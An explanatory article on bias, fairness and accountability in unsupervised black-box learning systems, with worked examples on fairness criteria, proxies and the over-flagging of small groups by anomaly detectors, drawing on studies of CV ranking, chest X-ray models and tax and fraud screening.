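# Bias, fairness and accountability in unsupervised black-box learning systems

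## What are unsupervised black-box systems, and where do they affect people?

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program looks for patterns in data that contain no record of the right answers. For example, a program given a million insurance claims and no list of the fraudulent ones can sort the claims into groups, pick out unusual ones, or turn each claim into a short list of numbers for another program to use. A black box is a system whose workings are secret, too complex for people to follow, or both. Unsupervised black-box systems help tax offices and insurers choose whom to investigate, employers choose whom to interview, and hospitals choose which patients need attention first. Many of these are consequential decisions, meaning they materially affect a person's rights, income, liberty, health or opportunities. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists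 therefore ask whether these systems treat groups of people fairly, and who is accountable when they do not.

Research on fairness developed around supervised systems, which learn from past examples labeled with the correct answers. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) describes the literature as largely concerned with supervised tasks, and *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) calls the fairness of unsupervised systems underexplored. Much of the standard vocabulary therefore depends on having correct answers, which unsupervised systems do not use.

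### Learning with and without right answers

Suppose an insurer wants software to choose which claims to investigate. It could train a supervised model on old claims, each with its features (the amount, the date, the make of car, the claimant's postcode) and a verdict of fraudulent or honest. The verdict is an outcome label, which is the recorded right answer for a case. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the verdicts as closely as possible, and the insurer then runs it on new claims.

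The insurer could instead drop the verdict column and train an unsupervised model on the features alone. This model captures what claims usually look like and gives high scores to unusual ones. A high score from the supervised model means that the claim resembles claims the insurer once judged fraudulent, whereas a high score from the unsupervised model means only that the claim is unusual. To treat that score as a sign of fraud, the insurer has to assume that unusual claims are more likely to be fraudulent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) calls this approach "outliers-as-targets", in which the analyst looks for statistical outliers and hopes that they are the cases wanted.

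Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, give the usual reasons insurers use unsupervised methods to look for fraud. Fraud is rare and insurers lack the staff to investigate most claims, so they have few verdicts to learn from. Fraudsters also change tactics, which makes old verdicts less useful. The researchers caution, however, that some fraud is not anomalous, because fraudsters try to look ordinary, and that unusual claims can be legitimate. From a review of earlier research, they conclude that unsupervised methods often do worse than supervised ones.

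One of the studies cited there for that conclusion is more favorable to unsupervised learning than the citation suggests. *Detecting insurance fraud using supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, 2023) reports a field experiment with an insurance company in which both approaches found new fraudulent claims, using different information in the claims. It recommends using the two together. This evidence suggests that an unsupervised model can work where verdicts are scarce and can catch some cases that a model trained on verdicts would miss, but it doesn't show that the unsupervised model works better.

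Unsupervised models are harder to check than supervised ones because they have no known verdicts that an analyst can hold back from training and use as a test. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a literature review, found that studies using unsupervised methods often contained little evaluation of performance. Sometimes analysts can compare the results with outcomes the model didn't use. Stanford's *Unsupervised Learning*, a set of lecture slides, includes research that grouped breast cancer patients by gene activity, without using survival data, and then found that survival times differed between the groups. A fraud office can rarely check its model this well, because nobody investigates most of the claims the model doesn't flag.

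### Three families of method

Clustering divides cases into groups of similar members. In the best-known version, k-means, the analyst first picks the number of groups, *K*, and the program assigns every case to one of them at random. It then computes the centre of each group, which is the average of each feature over the group's members, and moves every case to the group whose centre is nearest. It repeats those two steps until no case moves. The aim is to make the total spread inside the groups as small as possible:

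$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i,i'\in C_k}\sum_{j}(x_{ij}-x_{i'j})^2$$

Here $C_k$ is the *k*th group, $|C_k|$ is its size, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature *j* for case *i*. Each round lowers this total, but the procedure can settle on a grouping that is not the best available. In the Stanford slides, six runs on the same data with three groups ended with totals of 235.8 (four times), 310.9 and 320.9. Analysts handle this by running the program repeatedly and keeping the grouping with the lowest total. Repetition does not help with the other choices, such as which features to include, whether to rescale them, and how many groups to ask for. There is no agreed method for choosing the number of groups. If people are described by income in euros and age in years, rescaling may move someone to a different group, and there is no list of true groups to check either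 result against.

Anomaly detection, also called outlier detection, scores each case by how far it departs from what is usual in the data. Cases that score above a threshold are flagged. The isolation forest, the method that Debener and colleagues single out, cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen features until each case stands alone. Few cuts are needed to separate unusual cases from the rest, so fewer cuts mean a higher score. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Training makes it good at rebuilding common kinds of record, so a large rebuilding error marks a record as unusual.

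The third family produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent people, texts or images so that similar items lie close together. The simplest way to get one is dimensionality reduction, which replaces many columns of data with a few. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the weighted sum of the original features that varies most from case to case, with the squared weights adding up to one. It then finds a second such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

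The Stanford slides apply PCA to four figures for each US state: arrest rates for murder, assault and rape, and the share of people living in urban areas. The first component has weights of 0.54, 0.58 and 0.54 on the crimes and 0.28 on urban share, so it works as a rough score for violent crime. The second has a weight of 0.87 on urban share. Together they summarize each state in two numbers instead of four. A person labels the first component a crime score after looking at the weights, since nobody asked the program to produce one.

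Most modern embeddings of text and images come from self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting hidden or altered parts of its data, such as the next word of a sentence or a blanked-out patch of a photograph. The hidden part serves as the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way on enormous amounts of text. Developers then tune them on example answers that people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's answers. These examples and ratings are human-made labels, so a finished chatbot is only partly unsupervised.

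### Where these systems are in use

That mixture is typical. Few systems that affect people are entirely unsupervised, so it helps to identify which component in each use learned without outcome labels.

The fullest account comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a model for individual tax returns that computes an expected amount for every line the taxpayer filled in, compares it with the amount reported, and gives the widest gaps the highest risk scores. The model trains on current returns and does not use past audit results. An older supervised score, in use since 1969, selects the return, and the unsupervised model then sends its top three suspect issues to an examiner, who may disregard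 them. A related model for mid-sized corporations scores the whole return, and the IRS uses it to help select some of the returns it examines. TIGTA criticized the IRS for lacking an adequate process to check whether the models, once in use, perform better than the methods they replaced.

Like other insurers, health insurers have too few verdicts on whether claims are fraudulent. *CleverCatch* (2025), a paper on health-care fraud, cites an autoencoder that researchers trained on unlabelled claims to find providers billing for too many procedures. In that system, the detector itself is unsupervised.

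In customer segmentation, the whole grouping step is unsupervised. A company clusters people by household income, occupation, distance from the nearest city or purchase history, and staff then decide which cluster gets which offer. The stakes are low when the offer is for shoes but higher when it is for a loan or a job.

CV-ranking software usually combines unsupervised and supervised learning. It turns CVs and job advertisements into embeddings, then either ranks candidates by how close their embeddings are to the job's or feeds the embeddings to another model. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) describes a version of the second approach. LinkedIn's system learned representations of entities such as skills and companies from the links between them, partly without outcome labels, and then trained ranking models on how recruiters and candidates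 had responded to one another.

Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, can use models built in a similar way. For *Health System-Scale Language Models Are All-Purpose Prediction Engines* (2023), Jiang and colleagues pretrained a language model on unlabelled clinical notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. They then tuned it on recorded outcomes to predict, among other things, which patients would die in hospital or be readmitted within a month. Only the pretraining was unsupervised, but an error that falls mainly on one group of patients could come from either stage.

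### What makes a system a black box

The "black box" in the title of law professor Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) means both a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, and a device whose workings nobody outside can see. Pasquale complains that companies and governments record people in ever finer detail, while those people cannot find out where the data go or what consequences follow.

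*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) divides the second meaning into three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. For example, the published version of the TIGTA audit blacks out the description of the data behind the corporate tax model. A tax agency has an obvious motive for this, since taxpayers who knew what data the model used could tailor their returns to it. The second is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it would help them little. The third is complexity. A model with very many interacting parts does not break down into steps that a person can follow, even one of the engineers who built it. The distinction matters for remedies because an order to disclose the code removes the secrecy but not the complexity.

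Unsupervised methods differ a good deal in how easily people can interpret them. Anyone can read the centre of a k-means cluster as a row of averages, or the weights in a principal component, but the hundreds of numbers in a pretrained embedding have no individual meanings. Vandervorst and colleagues designed their supervised fraud model to avoid what they call "opaque embeddings" because, they argue, insurers are a regulated industry and need to trace each prediction back to particular facts.

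Surveys of AI ethics tend to approach the subject through opacity. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Vincent Müller writes that in supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning alike, the programmer does not really know which patterns the system has used. He adds that this opacity makes bias in decisions hard to detect. He discusses bias separately, focusing mainly on prejudice already present in the data, as in police records of suspects' skin colour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also covers machine bias and opacity in separate parts. Müller does not treat the absence of right answers as a difficulty of its own. For unsupervised systems it may be a larger difficulty than opacity, since it would remain even if all the code were public and every engineer understood it.

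### Two kinds of missing label

Data can lack group labels as well as outcome labels. A group label records a person's protected attribute, such as sex, age or ethnicity. The word "unsupervised" refers only to outcome labels, so the data for either a supervised or an unsupervised model may include or lack group labels. For example, an insurer that has investigated a few hundred claims and never asked about ethnicity has few outcome labels and no group labels for ethnicity.

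The term "unsupervised" can mislead in technical papers because it doesn't always refer to missing outcome labels. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* calls its audit unsupervised because it needs no predefined group labels, and calls the correction that follows supervised because that step uses groups. Neither step involves an outcome label. An auditor needs group labels to tell which groups are flagged, and outcome labels to tell whether the flags were right.

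### The standard fairness criteria

*Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) collects 15 distinct notions of fairness. Most of them rest on four ideas, which can be defined with an invented example. In the example, a system screens 1,000 claims from each of two groups and, unlike in most real cases, we know which claims were fraudulent.

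| | Group A | Group B | Needs outcome labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Flagged | 240 | 170 | No |
| Fraudulent | 200 | 100 | Yes |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 160 | 80 | Yes |
| Flagged but honest | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| Flag rate | 24% | 17% | No |
| Share of fraudulent claims flagged | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 67% | 47% | Yes |

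Demographic parity requires equal flag rates across groups, or P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B), where *D* = 1 means a flag and *G* is the group. The system fails this test, flagging 24% of claims in group A and 17% in group B. Equal opportunity requires the system to detect true cases at the same rate in both groups, so P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G*) must be the same for each, where *Y* = 1 means fraud. The system passes, detecting 80% of fraudulent claims in each group. The false positive rate, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*), is the share of honest claims that the system flags, and it is also equal across the groups. Calibration across groups requires a given score to mean the same thing for both groups. Here the only scores are flag and no flag, so the fraudulent share of flagged claims must match across groups, and so must the fraudulent share of unflagged claims. The system fails because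 two-thirds of flagged claims are fraudulent in group A, but less than half are in group B.

Careful tuning would not remove that failure, because the share that truly has the property (the base rate) is 20% in one group and 10% in the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when base rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated for both groups and also balance its errors between them, so somebody has to choose which criterion matters more.

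All four comparisons need group labels, and all but demographic parity also need the outcome, *Y*. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* includes demographic parity among the criteria defined with respect to outcome labels. That fits the supervised setting in which most researchers use it, but the formula doesn't include *Y*, so anyone who can count flags by group can compute it.

An insurer using an unsupervised fraud detector has only the counts in the first two rows of the table above: 1,000 claims in each group, with 240 flagged in group A and 170 in group B. These counts are consistent with the rest of the table, in which honest people in both groups have the same 10% risk of being flagged. They are equally consistent with each group containing 100 fraudulent claims, 80 of which the system caught. In that case, the system would have flagged 160 of the 900 honest claims in group A, a false positive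 rate of 18%, compared with 10% in group B. Researchers have devised notions of fairness for clustering and anomaly detection that are meant to need less information, but the insurer cannot tell from these flag counts which case is true. It would have to investigate the flagged claims and a sample of the unflagged ones to find out.

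## How can a system that was never given labels be biased?

There is a reasonable but disputed argument that unsupervised systems should be fairer than supervised ones. Suppose an insurer's investigators have for years been quick to suspect claimants from one part of town. A supervised model trained to match their verdicts will reproduce that suspicion. An unsupervised model isn't trained on the verdicts, so it can't copy them. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) describe this as a common assumption about image models and reject it. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the more cautious claim that, in theory, a model trained without explicit labels has less opportunity to inherit the biases of human labelers.

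Training a system without labels removes only one source of bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses a synthetic set of CVs with two kinds of suitability score, one biased by gender and one not. A model trained on the biased scores would learn their bias, which a model that uses no scores would avoid. But that model could still be biased by people's decisions about whose records to collect, what to record about them, how to measure similarity and what the model should optimize.

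### How bias enters without verdicts

Most training procedures minimize an error added up over all the records, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose an autoencoder learns to rebuild 950 records from one group and 50 from another. A change to the model that lowers the error by 0.1 on each of the 950 and raises it by 1 on each of the 50 reduces the total by 95 − 50 = 45, so training favors the change. The model gets better on average but much worse for the small group, which is one reason anomaly detectors can over-flag minorities. Real data are often lopsided too. *ConFit v2* (2025), which describes a system that matches CVs to jobs, reports that men wrote 72% of the training CVs for which the candidate's gender was available. That system learns from outcome labels (whether the candidate was accepted), but the imbalance in the CVs would remain without them.

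The choice of features can also introduce bias. Suppose a bank records mortgage payments but not rent. Its data then show which homeowners pay reliably, but not which tenants do. A clustering program will treat tenants as more alike than they are, so it will sort people less precisely in any ethnic group where most people rent.

Even with the right people and features in the data, somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose there are three customers: Ann is 25 and earns €30,000, Ben is 60 and earns €30,500, and Cleo is 26 and earns €32,000. If the program computes straight-line distance from the raw figures, Ann is about 501 units from Ben and 2,000 from Cleo, so it would group her with Ben. Analysts usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first. If that is 15 years for age and €10,000 for income, Ann is 2.33 units from Ben and only 0.21 from Cleo. The raw figures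 make age almost irrelevant, while rescaling them groups customers largely by age, even though nobody chose to group them that way.

The choice of training objective can also affect bias. PCA, for example, preserves a difference between groups that produces a lot of variation and may discard one that produces little. Sirotkin and colleagues' experiments, described below, suggest that neural networks trained on the same photographs with different objectives learn different associations.

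### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

An organization worried about bias may delete the columns for sex, age or ethnicity, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness". It fails because the remaining data contain proxies, which are features that correlate with a protected attribute, as postcode does with ethnicity.

Deleting the obvious proxies as well does not solve the problem, because many weak proxies can combine into a strong one. If 16 features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of only 0.2 with age, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation with age of √(16 × 0.2²) = 0.8. An analyst who checked the features one at a time would see no correlation above 0.2. Real features are correlated with one another, so the combined correlation is usually lower than 0.8.

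Protected attributes are harder to remove from text than from a table. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, argue that taking names off CVs would not be enough, because schools, places and vocabulary also indicate who wrote them. They cite research which found that women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", that men more often used words like "repaired" and "competed", and that these differences correlated with who got hired. In some languages, grammar also reveals the writer's gender, as when a French manager's job title is *directeur* or *directrice*. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that gendered word forms moved CVs further up or down the rankings in French, Spanish and German than in English or Dutch. In English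 the shifts were smaller than one position.

Deleting gender information can still help a little. When *ConFit v2* put back the gender information it had removed from the CVs, the gap between men and women in one version's rankings widened by about 10%. There was already a gap without that information.

### Recovering age from data without ages

*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* tests how strongly a withheld attribute can reappear in an unsupervised representation. The researchers first used 22 questions on ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, answered by 1,528 to 4,018 people in each of five countries, and withheld the respondents' ages. They also used US census surveys from 1994 and 1995, withholding age, income and capital gains. From the census data, they removed every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3, which left 25 of 40 columns. After they dropped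 incomplete records, 27,024 people remained.

The method, SOMtime, uses a self-organizing map, a grid of units that each hold a list of numbers in the same format as a record. Training takes the records one at a time, finds the unit closest to each, and moves that unit and its neighbors on the grid slightly toward the record. Similar records therefore end up near each other on the grid. Each person gets three coordinates. The first two give the position of the unit closest to their record, and the third is the distance between that unit and the record, which measures how badly the map fits the person. The researchers correlated this third coordinate with the withheld attribute.

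They compared the result with five other methods: PCA, autoencoders, and three techniques for drawing maps of complicated data (UMAP, t-SNE and Isomap). They gave these methods an advantage by looking for the single coordinate, or combination of coordinates, that best matched the withheld attribute. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

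| Data | Withheld attribute | SOMtime | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Canada | Age | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Survey, Germany | Age | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Survey, Romania | Age | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Survey, China | Age | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Survey, United States | Age | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| US census | Age | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| US census | Income | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| US census | Capital gains | 0.43 | 0.40 |

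A short proof connects correlations like these to unequal treatment. Let *ζ* be a person's position along some direction in the representation, with standard deviation *σ*. Let *s* be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, let *p* be the share of people with *s* = 1, and let *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ be the average positions of the two groups. The overall average of *ζ* is *pμ*₁ + (1 − *p*)*μ*₀, so the covariance of *ζ* and *s* is

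$$\operatorname{Cov}(\zeta,s)=p\mu_1-p\,[\,p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_0\,]=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation *r* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *s* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Substituting and rearranging gives

$$|\mu_1-\mu_0|=\frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With *r* = 0.8 and two groups of equal size (*p* = 0.5), the gap is 0.8*σ*/0.5, or 1.6 standard deviations. If positions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a company that selects everyone above the midpoint between the two averages would select about 91% of one group and 9% of the other, which is a large violation of demographic parity.

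The formula applies to two groups, however, and age has more than two values. Splitting people at the median age usually lowers the correlation. For normally distributed data, it would fall from 0.8 to about 0.64, and the gap would fall to about 1.3 standard deviations. The formula also needs the Pearson correlation, which reached 0.80 in this study, rather than the Spearman correlation of 0.85. More importantly, the gap is a worst case, which arises when the representation is used to read off position along the leaking direction. A use that ignored that direction would not inherit the gap, so *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* goes too far when it concludes that any later use inherits the dependence.

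The methods that analysts ordinarily use leaked much less information about age. PCA leaked less partly because it keeps the directions with the most variation, and the traces of age were weak and spread over many questions. SOMtime is also an unusually large self-organizing map. By the study's formula for grid size, the Canadian map had about 195,000 units for 4,018 respondents. Even so, the common methods had Pearson correlations with age as high as 0.43, which in the two-group example above would mean selecting about 68% of one group and 32% of the other. The study did not test race or sex, which would need different measures, according to the study.

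### Early evidence from pretrained models

Researchers had found social associations in unsupervised models well before this, starting with word embeddings, which reflect the words that appear near each word in billions of words of text. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced a test for them modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words. The version for embeddings replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words *A* and *B*, such as career words and family words, the test computes

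$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then averages *s* over a set of male words, subtracts the average over a set of female words, and divides by the standard deviation of *s* across both sets. The result is an effect size, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original study found sexist and racist associations in embeddings, along with harmless ones such as flowers with pleasantness. These associations came from which words people write together, in text that no one had labeled.

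Steed and Caliskan (2020) applied the same formula to pictures in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. They tested two models that had learned from 1.2 million web photographs without using labels. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learned to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph. Of 15 associations that psychologists had documented in people, eight appeared in at least one model. Both models associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 in iGPT and 0.74 in SimCLRv2. They also associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons, with effect sizes of 0.86 and 1.38 respectively.

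These results are weaker evidence than the effect sizes suggest. The weapons test used six pictures of each group of people, and the disability test used four. Steed and Caliskan counted a result if the probability of it arising by chance was below 10%, so about three of the 30 tests (15 on each model) would pass even if there were no associations. At least 13 passed, well above that number. But a test of whether Black or White faces lay closer to pleasant images found no significant difference, and a similar test of skin tone gave effect sizes of 1.26 in iGPT and −0.19 in SimCLRv2.

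Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 such tests on 11 self-supervised models that shared one network design and one set of training photographs but differed mainly in their training task. At a 1% significance threshold, the model trained to recognize a picture's rotation showed no biases, and one trained by clustering showed two. Contrastive models, which are trained to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently, showed between 8 and 12. Accuracy did not explain the pattern, since one of the least accurate models was among the most biased.

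The same experiments revealed a serious problem with the test, because an untrained network with random weights also appeared to show many biases. The researchers retested 13 of these biases after scrambling the pixels in some of the test pictures, which left only those pictures' overall brightness and color, and 11 of the biases remained. Pleasant test pictures tended to be brighter than unpleasant ones, and pictures of light skin tended to be brighter than pictures of dark skin, so some of the skin-tone effect in iGPT may have come from brightness. Brightness cannot easily explain why trained models given identical test pictures ranged from 0 biases to 12, so the finding about training tasks is better supported than any single association.

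### Ranking CVs with embeddings

Those models are now obsolete, and tests of association don't measure how people are affected. More recent work measures decisions. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and added names typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women to the CVs. They embedded the CVs and job descriptions with three models that were then among the best freely available. For each job description, they selected the 10% of CVs with the closest embeddings, as a recruiter might when drawing up a longlist. Each CV appeared with names from all four groups, so an unbiased model would select the groups equally often.

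CVs with White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and CVs with Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White male names did better than Black male names in every test. These percentages show how often the tests found a statistically significant difference, not how large an applicant's disadvantage was. With more than three million comparisons, even small differences can be significant.

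The racial result also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the US population. When the researchers used White and Black names of equal frequency, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how often the names appeared in the models' training text rather than from what the models associated with them. Applicants' names do differ in frequency, so the gap still matters to them. But the cause looks more like unequal representation in the training text than learned hostility, and those may call for different remedies.

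A name might also matter simply because embeddings are sensitive to any change in a document. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) controls for this by also testing edits that carry no information about the applicant (swapping random characters in CVs and replacing line breaks with spaces). If those edits move a CV as far as a new name does, the model is fragile in general. Only the extra movement caused by changing the name counts as evidence of bias.

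### Reading chest X-rays without diagnostic labels

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model for reading chest X-rays, on five collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Its developers had trained it on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without labels for the diseases present. To use it, a doctor supplies a pair of sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model computes which is closer to the image.

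The model matched or beat radiologists' overall accuracy on several conditions. But on 666 images that three radiologists had also read, the share of sick patients missed varied more between groups for the model than for the radiologists. In a much larger collection from Boston, the model was more likely to call sick patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The gap was larger for some combinations, such as Black women. In the Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

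Yang and colleagues then froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' attributes from its embeddings. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.92 for being female, 0.94 for being aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for being Black. Radiologists looking at the same X-rays did barely better than chance on race. This shows that the embeddings contain information about race, but not that the model uses it to diagnose. It is hard to determine whether a model relies on irrelevant features.

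The study also compared CheXzero with a supervised model of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on held-out images from the Boston hospital whose X-rays it was trained on, but the supervised model generally had smaller gaps on images from other hospitals. Training without diagnostic labels was therefore not reliably fairer than training with them. Part of the reason may be that CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports, which contain human judgments about what is wrong with a patient. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in some groups, their reports will omit it more often in those groups too.

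### Pretraining or later tuning?

Most models in use have had further training after unsupervised pretraining. That training can add or remove bias, so such results may not come from the pretraining. CheXzero started from CLIP, an existing general-purpose model of images and text, so its gaps could have come from CLIP's training or from the X-rays and reports it was then trained on.

The three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested are all built on Mistral-7B, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Different teams then tuned it, directly or through an intermediate model, so that matching texts would have similar embeddings. One of the three models produced all the cases in which Black names did better, and a different one produced all the cases in which female names did better. Since the models share their pretraining, tuning must account for those differences.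 The advantage for White names that all three models share could come from either stage, because the study did not test Mistral-7B without the tuning.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compares models before and after tuning, using 99,000 short biographies from 28 professions. Yadav measured how similar the embeddings of men's and women's biographies were within each profession. Before tuning, the average similarity was 0.776. Tuning a model to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones left it at 0.764, a statistically undetectable change. Training it to imitate another model's outputs lowered it to 0.599. This large drop may not reflect greater bias, because the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav shifted all the embeddings so that their average was zero. Tuning may have moved all the embeddings apart, regardless of gender. A second test, of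 stereotyped sentences, partly supported the idea that imitation had increased bias.

Chatbots go through still more tuning, and their behavior varies even more. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited White applicants to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier experiment with real employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models released from 2024 onward, nine favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the newer models also favored women.

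This reversal is hard to explain by pretraining on human text alone, since people were still writing prejudiced text in 2024. Gao and colleagues think developers' later tuning caused it. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and the models also differ in size, design and pretraining data. Still, the result shows that knowing a chatbot's pretraining text was biased isn't enough to predict how the finished chatbot will treat applicants.

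The size of a measured racial gap also depends on which CVs are compared. Of the models *FAIRE* (2025) tested, Llama 3.3 70B had the largest racial gaps, scoring CVs marked as Asian or Black about 0.35 points below the originals. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap between Black and White applicants in the same model. The two findings are compatible because in *FAIRE* the model scored CVs from every racial group below the original CV. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) likewise found that adding a name to a CV lowered its score with some chatbots and raised it with others. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of the time, the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

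An auditor can find out which stage of training produced a gap only by running the same test on the model before and after each stage. Yadav could do this because the original models are public. An employer who rents a finished chatbot can measure how it ranks applicants, but cannot trace the cause of any gap without the developer's help.

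## Why do anomaly detectors flag some groups more than others?

An anomaly detector's score measures only how unusual a record is, so the detector tends to flag people from any group that looks unusual in the data, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Researchers can often explain an unequal flag rate by looking at how the score works, because anomaly detectors are much simpler than chatbots.

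### Two common scores

An autoencoder's anomaly score is the error it makes in rebuilding a record:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-G(x)\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the record's list of features, *G*(*x*) is the rebuilt list, and the squared double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between the two. If a claim has the features (3, 5) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (2, 7), the score is 1² + 2² = 5.

A one-class model scores each record by its distance from a centre. A neural network *φ* turns every record into a new list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that these lists lie as close as possible to a fixed point *c*. The score is

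$$s(x)=\lVert \varphi(x)-c\rVert^2$$

*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) treats autoencoders and one-class models as forms of compression. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers, while a one-class model maps the whole dataset toward one point. Both give high anomaly scores to records that compress badly. According to *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024), when one group is much larger than another, the training objectives of most detectors tend to concentrate on the larger group alone.

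### A worked example

Suppose a fraud office has records on 1,000 people, with a single feature that is a proxy for group membership and has nothing to do with fraud. The 950 people in group A have values around 0, the 50 in group B have values around 10, and the variance within each group is 1. The fraud rate is 2% in both groups, so A has 19 fraudsters and B has one.

Let the score be a person's squared distance from the average of all 1,000 people. This is the simplest form of one-class model, in which the network leaves the data unchanged. An autoencoder would give the same scores if it had so little capacity that it rebuilt every record as the same number, because the average minimizes the total squared error.

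The overall average is (950 × 0 + 50 × 10)/1,000 = 0.5. A group's average squared distance from this overall average equals the group's variance plus the squared gap between the two averages. For A this is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and for B it is 1 + 9.5² = 91.25. If the office investigates the 5% of people with the highest scores, almost all of them will be from group B.

| | 950 in A, 50 in B | 500 in each |
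|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average score in A | 1.25 | 26 |
| Average score in B | 91.25 | 26 |
| Flagged from A | about 0 | about 25 |
| Flagged from B | about 50 | about 25 |
| Frauds found, on average | 1 | 1 |

The office will find about one fraud among those 50 people, as many as it would find by picking 50 names at random. It will also investigate nearly every honest person in group B and miss all 19 fraudsters in group A.

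With 500 people in each group, the average moves to 5 and the gap disappears. The detector is still useless because it ranks people on a feature unrelated to fraud, but the time the office wastes on its flags is now split equally between the groups.

More generally, let *q* be group B's share of the population and *Δ* the gap between the two groups' averages. The overall average then lies *qΔ* from group A's average and (1 − *q*)*Δ* from group B's, so the difference between the groups' average scores is

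$$(1-q)^2\Delta^2-q^2\Delta^2=(1-2q)\,\Delta^2$$

The difference grows as group B shrinks, but it is zero whenever *Δ* is zero. A small group therefore stands out only if it also differs from the majority on the features in the data.

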